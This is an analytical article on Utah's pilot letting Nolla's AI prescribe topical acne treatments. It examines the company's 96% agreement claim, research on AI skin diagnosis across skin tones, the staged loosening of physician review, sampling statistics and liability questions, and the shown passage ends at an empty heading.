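The cheapest alternative is adapalene gel, a retinoid similar to tretinoin, which the FDA has allowed people aged 12 and over to buy without a prescription since 2016. A tube often costs less than $20 and lasts for weeks. Someone with mild acne can buy it at a drugstore along with benzoyl peroxide, another treatment that the Academy strongly recommends.

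The FDA allows adapalene, a retinoid, to be sold without a prescription for people as young as 12, so it is hard to argue that an AI supervised by physicians is too dangerous to recommend a retinoid to an adult. But adapalene's availability also weakens the case for the pilot, because an AI prescriber adds less when a treatment is already easy to get. Nolla's app would most help people who have tried drugstore products without success, can't tell which treatment to use next, or tend to give up after two weeks of peeling. For people who tend to give up, weekly check-ins may help more than the prescription.

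Fadul also argues that the app could free dermatologists for more serious work, such as treating melanoma. It would do so only if Nolla's patients would otherwise have seen a dermatologist, but many would have sought treatment online or at a drugstore, or gone without.

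## How well can software diagnose acne and choose a treatment?

Software can probably grade ordinary acne about as well as a dermatologist, at least in photos like its training photos. There is much less evidence that it can tell acne from similar conditions in someone who hasn't seen a clinician, and very little that it can choose a treatment that works. Nolla's public evidence is mostly one percentage, which the company hasn't explained.

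### What does Nolla's 96% figure mean?

Nolla says licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's treatment recommendations in real-world cases, according to ASCO AI in Oncology. Nolla's chief medical advisor, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested "10,000 plus cases" before the launch, but he didn't say whether the 96% figure came from them. If it did, clinicians disagreed with the AI in up to 400 cases. The disagreements could have been over something as minor as the strength of a cream or as serious as a wrong diagnosis.

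The company doesn't appear to have disclosed:

- how many cases the figure covers, or how it chose them
- whether the clinicians were dermatologists, and whether they worked for Nolla
- whether they saw the AI's recommendation before making up their own minds
- whether agreeing meant choosing the same drug and strength, or just finding the AI's choice acceptable
- how often they agreed about the diagnosis and the severity
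- whether the AI did equally well on light and dark skin

Nolla doesn't seem to have published a study supporting the figure either. The clinicians who reviewed its proposal for the state may have seen more evidence, since the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy asks them to assess it.

The 96% may come from Nolla's 2025 service, in which clinicians reviewed the AI-supported treatment plans. If so, the clinicians could see the AI's answer, and the figure is closer to an approval rate than to a test score.

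The figure also covers treatment rather than diagnosis, and a clinician can agree with the AI's treatment even when its diagnosis is wrong. Azelaic acid, for example, treats both acne and rosacea. If the AI mistook rosacea for acne and recommended azelaic acid, a clinician could reasonably approve it, and the case would count as a success.

### Nolla's study of diagnosis

Nolla has registered a study that does measure diagnosis. The registry entry, Nolla Health's *Evaluation of One-Shot Vision Differential Diagnosis*, describes a test of a system called AIMD.1 in two parts:

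1. The AI and the clinicians each look at single images and list the five most likely diagnoses. The 11,500–15,000 images cover 48 groups of diseases. Most come from search engines and open collections, and about 1,000 come from Nolla.
2. The AI and the clinicians each diagnose simulated patients, who give more information over several steps of a conversation. There are about 380–500 of these cases.

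Nolla plans to recruit 10–30 clinicians. The main measure is how often the AI's top diagnosis matches the reference diagnosis. In the second part, the AI passes if the study can rule out that it is more than five percentage points worse than the clinicians.

This design is better than asking clinicians whether they approve of the AI's answer, because they have to reach their own. But the study includes no patients, and acne is at most a small part of it. Nolla assumed an accuracy of 70% when it planned the study. At that accuracy, the margin of error would be less than one percentage point across all the images, but about nine points for a single group of diseases with 100 images.

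Nolla doesn't say in the entry whether the Utah app uses AIMD.1. The entry lists the study as still enrolling, and Nolla writes there that rigorous benchmark testing is needed before clinical deployment. If the Utah app does use AIMD.1, the company seems to have started treating patients before it finished the testing it had called necessary.

### What have other researchers found?

Most research on AI and acne starts with people already known to have acne. *Artificial Intelligence in the Assessment and Grading of Acne Vulgaris* (Traini, Palmisano and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 studies. Sixteen graded severity, 12 located or counted spots, and only one tested whether software could detect if acne was present. Nolla's AI has to determine whether a patient has acne before it can do anything else, and it also has to check for other conditions that could explain the rash.

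The reviewers accepted only retrospective studies, so all 29 tested the software on pictures that researchers already had. Other studies may have tested such software on new patients. The reviewers found little testing on pictures from outside the collections that developers had used. Many developers also relied on the same public collection of 1,457 faces, so good results from several teams may partly reflect the same pictures.

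Seven of the studies used photos that patients took with their phones, which is the closest match to Nolla's app. Two of them give a sense of the results:

- Seité and colleagues (2019), in *Development and accuracy of an artificial intelligence algorithm for acne grading from smartphone photographs*, used 5,972 pictures of 1,072 patients from several ethnic groups. Their software gave the same severity grade as dermatologists about 68% of the time.
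- Huynh and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Acne Object Detection and Acne Severity Grading Using Smartphone Images and Artificial Intelligence*, trained software to find individual spots in 1,572 pictures and then work out a grade. It was right about 85% of the time.

The two teams used different scales and patients, so the second program isn't necessarily better. Both programs are several years old. Traini and colleagues stopped searching for studies in March 2025, and AI has improved quickly since, so current software may well do better than the software in the studies they reviewed.

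In a more recent study, *Deep Learning-Based Acne Severity Classification Using Standardized Facial Images of Japanese Patients*, Watanabe, Iinuma and colleagues (2025) trained software on about 240 pictures and tested it on 60 others. The software gave the same grade as the dermatologists for 90% of the test pictures, but with only 60 of them, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 95%.

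Their software recognized all 16 severe faces in the test. That is encouraging, because Nolla's AI has to hand severe cases to a physician, but a program that missed one severe case in six could still get all 16 right by chance. Watanabe and colleagues write that the software also found every moderate case, but their table gives 88.9%, which is impossible with the 14 pictures they list.

The team photographed patients with clinic equipment, at a fixed distance and under fixed lighting, while a patient using Nolla's app might be in a dim bathroom. The team also photographed each face from the front and both sides, and describes dividing the pictures by severity but not by patient. If views of the same person ended up in both the training and test sets, the software's task was easier than diagnosing someone new.

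Larger and more realistic studies are possible. *Educational Artificial Intelligence Software to Support Assessment of Atopic Dermatitis Severity* (Yamanaka, Pak and colleagues, 2026) used 3,676 phone pictures, taken under uncontrolled conditions, from 1,016 eczema patients at 16 Japanese institutions. A similar study of acne would be far more informative about Nolla's app than another test on clinic photos.

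### Does it work on all skin tones?

Nobody outside Nolla can tell how well its AI works on dark skin, and the wider research doesn't help much. Only 16 of the 29 studies that Traini and colleagues reviewed gave patients' ethnicity, and all of those except the study by Seité and colleagues involved mainly East Asian patients. Watanabe and colleagues write that developers have trained most acne software on white patients, which doesn't match the count from Traini's review. Either way, few teams seem to have tested one program on a wide range of skin tones.

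Skin tone can affect how accurately software grades acne. Redness is harder to see on dark skin, so software might miss it and grade the acne too low. Healed spots also leave brown marks more often on dark skin. Software might count those marks as active acne and grade it too high, which could keep a patient on a drug after it has worked.

Doctors are also less accurate at diagnosing skin disease on dark skin than on light skin. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh et al., 2024) tested 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians on pictures of 46 skin diseases. The gap was about four percentage points in both groups. AI suggestions made both groups more accurate overall but widened that gap among primary care physicians.

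The Utah pilot may not show how well the AI works on dark skin, because most people in the state are white. The first 100 patients could include only a handful with dark skin, and the AI could do badly with all of them without changing the overall agreement rate much. Nolla could report results by skin tone, as it plans to do in its registered study where it has skin-tone data.

### How often do dermatologists agree with each other?

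Dermatologists disagree fairly often, which limits what any agreement rate can show. The usual acne scales use words such as "few" and "some", which two careful doctors can read differently. Watanabe and colleagues blame this for some of their software's errors, most of which were one grade off, but they don't measure how often dermatologists differ.

If two dermatologists give the same grade to 80% of patients, a program that grades exactly like the first will match the second only 80% of the time. So an accuracy of 85% or 90% may be close to the best that anyone could achieve.

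*Validation of a Machine Learning-Derived Algorithm* summarizes the best-known comparison of software and clinicians on diagnosis, in which Liu and colleagues used online dermatology cases covering many skin conditions. The software's top diagnosis was right 66% of the time, compared with 63% for dermatologists, 44% for primary care physicians and 40% for nurse practitioners. A diagnosis counted as right if it matched the view of a panel of dermatologists, so even specialists often disagreed with each other. Acne is easier to recognize than many skin diseases, and dermatologists would probably do much better on it.

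Given these numbers, it matters who reviews Nolla's cases. The state requires Utah-licensed physicians but doesn't say in its published answers that they must be dermatologists. If the AI is better than a family doctor at telling rosacea from acne, the doctor will be wrong in some of the cases where they disagree, and if it is worse, the doctor may not notice its mistakes.

Agreement on treatment should be even lower, because guidelines often allow several choices. One dermatologist might start a patient on tretinoin, another on azelaic acid and a third on a combination, and all three could be right. Clinicians choosing independently would therefore be unlikely to match Nolla's AI 96% of the time. More likely, the clinicians behind that figure saw the AI's choice first or only had to find it acceptable. The short list of treatments could also have made agreement easier.

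### Is a photo as good as a visit?

Photos seem to work about as well as office visits for following up acne that a doctor has already diagnosed. *A Randomized Trial to Evaluate the Efficacy of Online Follow-up Visits in the Management of Acne* (Watson and colleagues, 2010) assigned 151 patients with mild or moderate acne to online or office follow-ups. The online patients sent photos and answered questions. Among the 121 patients who finished, the number of inflamed spots fell by about seven in the online group and nine in the office group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

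But a dermatologist read the pictures in that trial, and patients had already been seen in person. The trial is therefore good evidence for the check-ins in Nolla's app but weaker evidence for the first diagnosis.

Photos are less reliable for diagnosing skin conditions in general. *Teledermatology for diagnosis and management of skin conditions* (Warshaw et al., 2011) found that doctors diagnosed more accurately in person than from photos in about two thirds of the studies comparing the two. Treatment decisions were about equally good overall, though remote care did worse for skin cancer.

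### What else could it be?

Most adults who download an acne app probably have acne, but some will have another condition. That risk rises with age, and the pilot accepts 50-year-olds as well as 19-year-olds. The table lists some of the main possibilities and what happens if the AI treats them as acne. It is based on general dermatology because Nolla hasn't explained how its software handles each one.

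| Condition | Typical clues | What an acne cream may do |
|---|---|---|
| Rosacea | Flushing and lasting redness in the middle of the face, without blackheads | Tretinoin often stings and makes the redness worse; azelaic acid may help |
| Perioral dermatitis | Small bumps around the mouth, nose or eyes, often after using a steroid cream | Tretinoin can irritate it, and the rash may persist until the patient stops the steroid |
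| Yeast folliculitis | Itchy bumps of similar size, often on the forehead, chest and back | Clindamycin doesn't kill yeast and may let it spread |
| Bacterial folliculitis | Pimples around hairs, often where the patient shaves | Clindamycin may help, unless the bacteria are resistant |
| Lupus | A rash across the cheeks that gets worse in the sun, sometimes with joint pain | Irritation, and a delay in diagnosing a disease that can damage the kidneys |
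| Basal cell skin cancer | One shiny bump or sore that doesn't heal | Little or nothing, while the cancer keeps growing |

A wrong diagnosis in the first four rows usually leads to a few weeks of irritation or a rash that doesn't clear. Among people who think they have acne, lupus and skin cancer are much rarer, but diagnosing them late can do lasting harm.

The AI may be able to recognize many of these conditions. Nolla says it trained its technology on more than one million dermatology cases covering 1,600 conditions, according to Athletech News, but that doesn't show how often the software is right. Software that recognizes rosacea in a test can still miss it in an app where nearly everyone has acne, if the developers have set it to expect acne.

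A face scan can't show that a rash itches, that it flares after a glass of wine, or that a lump feels deep and tender. Makeup and automatic photo filters can hide redness. The questionnaire can supply some of the missing information if it asks about itching, flushing and steroid creams, and if patients know that an asthma inhaler may contain a steroid.

The AI can also diagnose acne correctly but miss its cause. Acne with irregular periods and new facial hair may be a sign of polycystic ovary syndrome, a common hormonal disorder, or, very rarely, a hormone-producing tumor. Steroids and lithium can cause acne-like breakouts. In these cases, a cream might improve the patient's skin and make the cause easier to overlook.

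A doctor examining a patient's acne may notice a suspicious mole beside it. The app's photos would show the mole too, but neither Nolla nor the state has said whether the app's software looks for anything other than acne. It should at least flag such a mole for a physician, since Fadul promotes the app as a way to free dermatologists to treat melanoma.

### Why agreement isn't the same as being right

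Suppose 1,000 people use an acne app, and 960 of them have acne while 40 have something else. If a program assumed everyone had acne and picked a reasonable cream for it, reviewers who made no mistakes would agree with it 96% of the time, even though it misdiagnosed the other 40 patients.

Nolla's AI may be far better than that program, but we can't tell from the 96% figure. We would need separate results for the patients who turned out not to have acne. If such patients are rare, the company would need to seek them out or test the AI on a set of cases that includes many of them.

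Reviewers make mistakes, and seeing the AI's answer can lead them to make more. *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl et al., 2020) found that good AI advice helped clinicians, but faulty advice misled even experts. A physician who sees "moderate acne, tretinoin" above a picture has to find a reason to object, rather than work out the diagnosis from the picture alone. Nolla's two reviewers work independently of each other, but the state doesn't say whether either makes a diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

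Two reviewers can also make the same mistake because they both work from the information the AI gathered, as Doctronic's physicians do. A second reviewer who examined the patient would catch more errors than one who read the same file.

A reviewer's disagreement with the AI doesn't always mean that the AI was wrong. A reviewer who prefers azelaic acid to tretinoin for a particular patient may be following habit. Reviewers should therefore record whether they consider the AI's choice unsafe or would just have chosen something else, because one missed case of lupus matters more than twenty differences in preference.

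### What would be better evidence?

The simplest improvement would be for dermatologists to examine a random sample of Nolla's patients in person, without seeing the AI's answer. They would record a diagnosis, a severity grade and the treatments they consider acceptable, and Nolla would report how the AI did on each. The sample should include people the AI turned away, because a system can look very accurate if nobody checks the cases it refuses.

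That would test the AI's decisions, but patients mainly care whether their skin improves. The most useful outcomes would be:

- how many patients have clear or almost clear skin after 12 weeks
- how many get new scars or lasting dark marks
- how many have side effects, and how many give up treatment because of them
- how many later turn out to have had a different condition
- how long patients who need stronger drugs wait to get them

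Nolla already scans patients' faces regularly, so it could collect much of this cheaply. But it shouldn't use the AI to grade its own results, because software that misses redness on dark skin at the start will probably miss it at week 12 too. The company would also need to follow up with people who cancel, since patients unhappy with their skin are more likely to leave.

A fair test also needs a comparison group. Acne comes and goes, and people tend to seek help when it is bad, so many would improve without the right cream. Nolla could randomly assign patients to the AI's choice or to a clinician's choice from the same short list, and have their skin graded by someone who doesn't know which they got.

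One small trial comes close to this. *Effectiveness of a Machine Learning-Enabled Skincare Recommendation for Mild-to-Moderate Acne Vulgaris* (Ghazanfar, 2025) tested software that recommended skincare products. The eight-week trial enrolled 68 people, and those grading the results didn't know which patients had used the software. Patients who followed its advice ended up with better skin and quality of life than those who chose their own products, according to EMJ's *Machine Learning Outperforms Self-Care in Acne Treatment Study*.

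This trial is the most direct evidence here that software can choose a useful acne treatment, but doing better than people who shop for themselves is a weak test. The trial didn't compare the software with a dermatologist, its participants already had acne, and at least one of the researchers was affiliated with NØIE, a Danish skincare company.

Recognizing a condition is also a different skill from knowing what to do about it. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported on a study in which AI seemed to help consumers understand a skin condition but had more room to improve in explaining what to do next. Nolla avoids part of that problem by giving patients a specific plan, but this makes it more important that the plan is right.

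Utah doesn't clearly require companies to report any of these outcomes. The Office's published reporting requirements cover agreement with physicians, hard stops, cases passed to a clinician, complaints and safety. Its director, Zach Boyd, told KSL that the monthly reports also include "any outcomes they've observed", which leaves the company to decide what to look for.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also promises that independent auditors will check developers' claims using "de-identified decision logs". This could make diagnoses hard to check, because Nolla's contract with the Office requires it to remove identifying details from individual records before sharing them for outside validation, and US privacy rules normally treat a full-face photo as one. An auditor might see that the AI diagnosed acne and that two physicians agreed, but not see the face. Close-up crops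 would help, although they could hide the pattern across the face that separates rosacea from acne. The contract also lets patients consent to sharing their data with a chosen third party, so Nolla could ask volunteers to let outside dermatologists see their photos.

Even if Nolla measures outcomes, physicians may stop reviewing every case before most patients' results are known. The company told ABC News that the first two stages last at least four and eight weeks, respectively. If both take the minimum time, that change could come just as the first patients reach 12 weeks of treatment.

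## How does physician review loosen, and can it catch errors?

Physicians start by approving each of Nolla's prescriptions before it goes out. Later they review every prescription afterward, and in the last stage they review only about one in ten. Advance approval can stop any error that shows in the patient's file. In the last stage, most patients who get the wrong cream will have to notice the problem themselves, because no physician will 've checked their prescription. Reviewing a small sample is more useful for measuring how often the AI makes mistakes than for protecting individual patients.

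### The three stages

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes the stages in its published answers:

1. Two independent Utah-licensed physicians review every prescription, and both must approve it before it goes to a pharmacy.
2. Physicians review prescriptions weekly, after the AI has sent them. A pilot can apply for this stage only after "sustained" concordance of at least 95% (the share of cases in which physicians agree with the AI) and no missed hard stops "across hundreds of cases".
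3. Physicians check a monthly sample of at least 10% of prescriptions. They also immediately review every reported adverse event or clinical disagreement.

According to ABC News, Nolla says each advance needs written approval from the state as well as good results. The Office says that missing a benchmark "stops the advance". Nolla may have suggested the 95% benchmark itself, since companies may propose their own, but the Office and the Division must approve all benchmarks before anyone signs.

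According to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, physicians in Doctronic's pilot must review the first 250 renewals in each drug group before the AI can act alone, and after that they sample about 10%.

Summaries of the stages differ, and the proposal attached to Nolla's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy overrides all of them, including the Office's own.

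### Where the accounts differ

| | Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy | Nolla, as quoted by ABC News | ASCO AI in Oncology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians per prescription in stage one | Two | Two | One |
| Size of stage one | "Hundreds of cases" before advancing | The first 100 patients | Limited to 100 patients |
| Review in stage two | Weekly | At least weekly | Daily |
| Size of stage two | Not given | Up to 500 patients | 500 patients |
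| Sample in stage three | At least 10% a month | 10% a month | Weekly, size not given |

Stage one almost certainly involves two physicians, since the state and the company both give that number. ASCO AI in Oncology cites Nolla's press release while ABC News quotes its blog post, so the company may have described its plan differently in each.

The other differences in timing may not be conflicts. A physician who reviews cases every day also meets a rule of "at least weekly", and four weekly samples could add up to the monthly 10%. Nolla may plan to do more than the state requires.

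It is harder to tell whether 100 patients is a minimum or a cap. If it is a cap, Nolla has to stop taking patients at 100 and wait for the state's approval. If it is a minimum, Nolla can keep adding patients while two physicians check everything. The Office's "hundreds of cases" doesn't fit a cap if it counts only first prescriptions, because 100 patients can't produce hundreds of those. It could fit if the Office also counts renewals or cases that the AI passed to a physician. The Office may also have meant the phrase as a general rule for its sandbox, not a description of Nolla's pilot.

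In stage one, a minimum would be better than a cap. A cap protects people when the AI acts alone, but in stage one, when patients are safest, it mostly limits how much the state can learn.

The conditions for advancing differ too. The Office requires that the AI miss no hard stops, while the condition Nolla mentions is that no serious adverse events occur. An AI that prescribed tretinoin to a woman who had said she was pregnant would have missed a hard stop even if she and the baby were fine. A severe allergic reaction that nobody could have predicted would count as a serious adverse event even if the AI had followed every rule. The safest reading is that Nolla must meet both conditions.

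The word "independent" is ambiguous. The Office refers to "two independent Utah-licensed physicians", which could mean that they don't work for Nolla. Nolla says the physicians "independently review" each prescription, which only means that neither relies on the other. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical advisor, is on the team overseeing the pilot, so at least some of the oversight comes from inside the company. Physicians on Nolla's payroll can still be careful and honest, but Nolla benefits if they reach 95%.

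### What sends the pilot back to full review?

Under the Office's rules, Nolla must report any critical system failure, data breach or severe adverse event within 24 hours. The AI then immediately loses the power to send prescriptions on its own, and physicians go back to reviewing all of them. The Office doesn't say whether one or two physicians must review each prescription, or what Nolla must do before full review can end again.

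It also doesn't specify when the 24 hours begin. Nolla can't report an event it hasn't heard about, and a hospital treating a patient for bowel inflammation has no particular reason to notify an acne app. The weekly check-ins should help with patients who keep answering them.

A slow decline might not set off any of these triggers. Suppose a software update cuts agreement from 96% to 90% during stage three. Missing the benchmark would stop the pilot from advancing, but stage three is the last stage. The Office also doesn't list falling agreement among the events that bring back full review. The Office could still step in, because it can end the contract at any time. A written rule would be safer than relying on someone to notice the decline, and Nolla's protocol may contain one.

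Returning to full review also requires enough physicians. If Nolla issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and each took five minutes to check, one physician would need about 83 hours a month to check them all. A company that had cut its medical staff to the number needed to review a 10% sample couldn't do this quickly, so patients would have to wait. Waiting a few days for an acne cream does little harm, unlike waiting for the blood thinners in Doctronic's pilot.

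The state has also promised outside checks, which Stevens (2026) reported alongside the new pilots in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* on the day Nolla announced its launch. The Office says that auditing firms and academic health organizations will stress-test the AI's guardrails. These tests could be especially useful for the hard stops, since few real patients will trigger them. A tester can create 200 fictional pregnant patients in an afternoon and check whether the AI refuses every one.

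Patients can also check with a physician themselves. The Office says anyone in an active pilot can request a free telehealth consultation at any hour. Nolla describes this as messaging a physician through the app, which is a bit less than a consultation. Neither the state nor the company has publicly promised how soon the physician will answer.

This helps patients who can tell that something is wrong. But if the AI has mistaken a patient's rosacea for acne, the patient may take the stinging and redness for tretinoin's usual side effects and keep using the drug.

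### How much can 100 patients prove?

If physicians agree with the AI on 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the agreement rate across thousands of similar patients could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. With 95% agreement across 300 cases, the range would narrow to about 92–97%, so it matters a lot whether the Office really waits for hundreds of cases.

The table shows how often different systems would pass the threshold, assuming that the state checks once, after exactly 100 prescriptions, and that each case is independent.

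| AI's true agreement rate | Chance of reaching at least 95 out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 6% |
| 92% | 18% |
| 95% | 62% |
| 96% | 79% |
| 98% | 98% |

The test usually stops an AI that physicians agree with 90% of the time, but one with 92% agreement would still pass almost one time in five. If Nolla's AI really matches clinicians 96% of the time, as the company says, it would still fail about one time in five.

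What happens after a failure therefore matters as much as the threshold. If Nolla could keep treating patients and apply again whenever its running score reached 95%, a mediocre system would have many chances to pass by luck. The Office's word "sustained" suggests it wants more than one good week. It would be better to fix the number of cases in advance and count all of them.

The result also depends on how the state combines the two physicians' reviews. If each physician disagrees with the AI on five prescriptions in 100, and they disagree on different ones, each has 95% agreement but both agree with the AI on only 90. Nolla would pass if the state averaged the two physicians' rates and fail if it counted only unanimous cases. The Office doesn't specify which method it uses.

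And agreement isn't the same as accuracy, since both physicians work from the file that the AI gathered.

The requirement of no missed hard stops tests the AI only on patients who should trigger one, so it is less strict than it sounds. If ten of the early patients were pregnant, were under 18 or had severe acne, an AI that misses a quarter of such patients on average would still catch all ten about 6% of the time. A miss would also go uncounted if the patient's answers were wrong and nobody found out.

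If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be almost 3%. With 500 patients, it could still be about 0.6%. Both rates are high for an acne cream, but the bigger problem is that even a bad prescriber would probably pass this test, because topical drugs so rarely cause serious harm. An AI whose poor choice of creams seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would have about a 90% chance of getting through its first 100 patients without a case, and about a 60% chance of getting through 500.

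So the limit to topical drugs makes the pilot safer and its safety record less informative.

### What changes when physicians review afterward?

In stage one, a physician who doubts a prescription can decline to approve it, and the patient never gets the drug. In stage two, the patient may already be using the drug by the time a physician reviews the prescription. A prescription issued just after one weekly review could wait nearly seven days for the next. To correct a mistake, the physician would have to contact the patient, explain why they should stop, and cancel anything left on the prescription. That takes more effort than withholding approval, so physicians may leave some doubtful prescriptions in place.

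Each case probably also gets fewer reviewers in stage two. Nolla says "a physician" reviews each case in that stage, compared with two in stage one. If each physician misses one error in five, and their misses are independent, both will miss only one in 25. In practice their misses are likely to overlap more than that, but a second reviewer is still worth having.

Suppose the AI just meets the 95% threshold and then treats 500 patients in stage two. About 25 of them would receive a prescription that the reviewing physician disagreed with. Many of these disagreements would be matters of preference, such as azelaic acid instead of tretinoin. A few could involve rosacea or severe acne, but a week's delay is tolerable in those cases because a week of the wrong cream usually does little harm. This is the best defense of stage two, and it holds only if the drugs are topical.

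Stage two would also produce much better evidence than stage one. If physicians agreed with the AI in 95% of 500 cases, the plausible range for the true agreement rate would shrink to about 93–97%.

### What can a 10% sample find?

Suppose that in stage three Nolla's AI issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month, five of them wrong, and physicians review 100 chosen at random. Each wrong prescription has a 90% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all five are left out is about 59% (0.9⁵). The sample therefore has roughly a 40% chance of including at least one wrong prescription.

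A physician may also miss errors that are in the sample. If the physician recognized only half of those errors, the chance of catching at least one would drop to about 23%.

Physicians would need to sample about 45% of prescriptions to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the five errors. But if the AI kept making five errors a month, three monthly samples would have about a 79% chance of including at least one. Sampling can therefore reveal a persistent fault within a few months, even though nine out of ten affected patients would get no routine review.

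The sample is less informative if the service is small. With 200 prescriptions a month, physicians would review about 20, and a single disagreement would move the monthly disagreement rate by five percentage points. The Office would have to combine several months of reviews to learn much, and Nolla might have changed the software by then.

The extra reviews in stage three help catch only some errors. Physicians review every case with a reported side effect, so an inflamed rash should get attention if the patient reports it. They must also review every clinical disagreement, but someone has to look at a case before they can disagree with the AI. For the 90% of cases outside the sample, that person would have to be a pharmacist, another doctor or a physician the patient messages. A pharmacist can spot a conflict with another prescription but doesn't see the photos.

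A purely random sample also spends most of its time on easy patients. Physicians would probably catch more by adding a second sample of risky cases, such as:

- patients whose severity score is just under the 3.5 cutoff
- patients over 40, who are more likely to have rosacea
- patients with dark skin
- patients whose acne hasn't improved after 12 weeks

Estimating the overall error rate would still require the random sample. The Office sets a minimum sample size but doesn't specify who draws the sample, and it would be better if someone other than Nolla did.

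The last stage would save little work at the scale of a pilot. If 500 patients joined over the eight-week minimum for stage two, a physician would have about 60 cases to review each week, which would take about five hours at five minutes each. Reviewing only 10% of cases would save the company roughly four and a half of those hours but lose most of the evidence, which is a poor trade for a pilot. It makes more sense if Nolla has thousands of patients, or if the state wants to learn whether the service can run with fewer physicians.

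### Does a clinician review every diagnosis first?

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy promises patients that pilots in which AI helps with diagnosis will have "a licensed clinician who reviews the work before it changes anyone's care". That is true in stage one but not in stage two, when the AI diagnoses acne and sends the prescription. The patient may then have been treated for several days before a physician opens the file. In stage three, clinicians may never review most patients' diagnoses.

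The Office comes close to admitting this when it writes in the next sentence that pilots begin under supervision and "move out of it on evidence, not on schedule". Together, the two sentences may describe only how a pilot begins. Similarly, when asked whether AI is prescribing autonomously without human oversight, the Office replies that no pilot "launches" without direct human oversight, which is accurate but covers only the launch.

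The assurance holds in stage two only if approving the rules the AI follows counts as reviewing its work. For renewals, the Office says that a physician approves each order either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI. But approving a rule that moderate acne gets tretinoin is very different from looking at a particular face and agreeing that it has moderate acne, and most patients would take the assurance to mean the second. The Office should limit the assurance to stage one, especially since Utah's draft definition of meaningful review requires a provider to look at the particular patient's case in advance.

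### Should AI ever prescribe on its own?

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US association of physicians, objects to where the stages lead, so moving through them more slowly wouldn't satisfy it. The AMA's *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don’t call it doctor* distinguishes AI as a tool that supports health care from the practice of medicine. The association has adopted a policy on those boundaries, and *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, which explains the policy, answers its title question with "not AI". The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, has argued that tools like Nolla's shouldn't practice medicine autonomously, according to the news summary that Responsibility2nd reposted.

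Stage one seems compatible with that position because two physicians decide what each patient gets. Stage two doesn't seem compatible, because the AI diagnoses the patient and issues the prescription before any physician has seen the case, and a review a week later doesn't change who made the decision.

Utah's reply is that an AI can earn autonomy. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), officials described their job as judging whether a company's use of AI is safe enough to justify relaxing the rules for a time. The stages of physician review apply the same idea within a pilot. Human doctors also earn their independence through training and exams, after which nobody checks most of their acne prescriptions. Nolla is asking for much less than a medical license for its AI, which would treat one condition with a few creams.

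The strength of this reply depends on what worries the AMA. If the worry is that AI makes more mistakes than physicians, a carefully staged pilot is a reasonable way to find out, and a permanent ban would prevent anyone from learning the answer. But no agreement rate could settle the objection that a person should make and answer for every medical decision. The AMA also represents people whose work such systems could replace, which is a reason to examine its arguments closely but not to dismiss them.

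For low-risk creams, the case for running Utah's test is stronger than the case against it. But Utah says autonomy must rest on evidence, and 95 agreements in 100 cases, most of them probably easy, is too little evidence. The policy would be stronger if physicians kept reviewing every case after the fact until several hundred patients had been through 12 weeks of treatment, and if the results were published before physicians began reviewing only a sample of cases.

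### Has the pilot moved beyond stage one?

Neither Nolla nor the state appears to have announced a change of stage or published results by early December 2026. Vohnoutka's November article isn't enough to show that the state had approved stage two.

If the pilot began on October 5, stage three can't start before December 28 under the minimum stage lengths Nolla gave. About 40 weeks of the pilot's first year would then remain, so physicians could be checking only samples for more than three quarters of that year.

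The Office requires monthly safety summaries and quarterly operational reports. At the fastest pace, Nolla could reach stage three about a week before its first full quarter ended. The Office would need the agreement figures before then to decide whether to approve each move, and it could publish them with each decision.

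## Who is responsible for a wrong prescription, and is state approval enough?

If a prescription from Nolla's AI injures a patient, the patient can sue the company and may also be able to sue the physician whose name is on the prescription. Utah's contract with Nolla leaves those rights in place and relaxes only the state's own rules. The contract can't guarantee that the pilot is legal, because federal law has separate requirements for medical software and for prescribers that a state can't waive.

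### Who can an injured patient turn to?

Each prescription goes to the pharmacy under the license and national provider number of a supervising physician, who is the prescriber of record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that in every clinical pilot, licensed professionals are responsible for what the AI does.

The company is responsible too. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that companies can't "broadly" disclaim liability for medical harm in their user terms, which seems to leave room for narrow disclaimers. Nolla's contract with the Office is stricter. It says Nolla's terms may not disclaim or limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's outputs, and it required Nolla to submit those terms to the Office before launch.

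This rule probably grew out of a problem with Doctronic. The main terms of Doctronic's 2025 contract contain no such ban, and Michelle Mello of Stanford pointed out in *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* that the company's terms of service disclaimed liability for its system. In slides for the Medical Licensing Board, Boyd listed liability among the policy areas stakeholders had asked the Office to examine.

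Before enrolling anyone, a company must also self-insure or buy malpractice insurance that explicitly covers harm from the AI's decisions. Doctronic has an insurance policy that holds its AI to the same standard of accountability as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The Office doesn't say which option Nolla chose. Self-insurance means paying claims from the company's own money, which offers patients less protection when the company is a startup. Acne creams rarely cause severe injuries, but a single one could cost more than the $4.5 million in funding Nolla announced in 2025.

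Insurance can also end before a patient makes a claim. Many malpractice policies pay only for claims that patients make while the policy is in force, and Nolla's pilot can last three years at most. The state should require coverage for claims that patients make after a pilot ends.

Patients keep their ordinary legal remedies, including malpractice suits. Nolla's contract protects those remedies a little less clearly than Doctronic's, which preserves them for "any individual harmed". Nolla's clause covers people "physically harmed" and makes an exception for matters related to the state's relief. A patient whose face scans leaked would have no physical injury, but could still rely on privacy law, which the Office says applies in full.

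The right to sue will be of little use to most acne patients, because expert witnesses in a malpractice case can cost tens of thousands of dollars and few lawyers would take one over six weeks of stinging skin. Filing a complaint is more realistic. The Office takes general concerns itself and wants complaints about deceptive business practices to go to the Division of Consumer Protection. It wants complaints about a practitioner's conduct to go to the Division, but Utah's contracts relax the Division's discipline.

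### What has Utah promised not to enforce?

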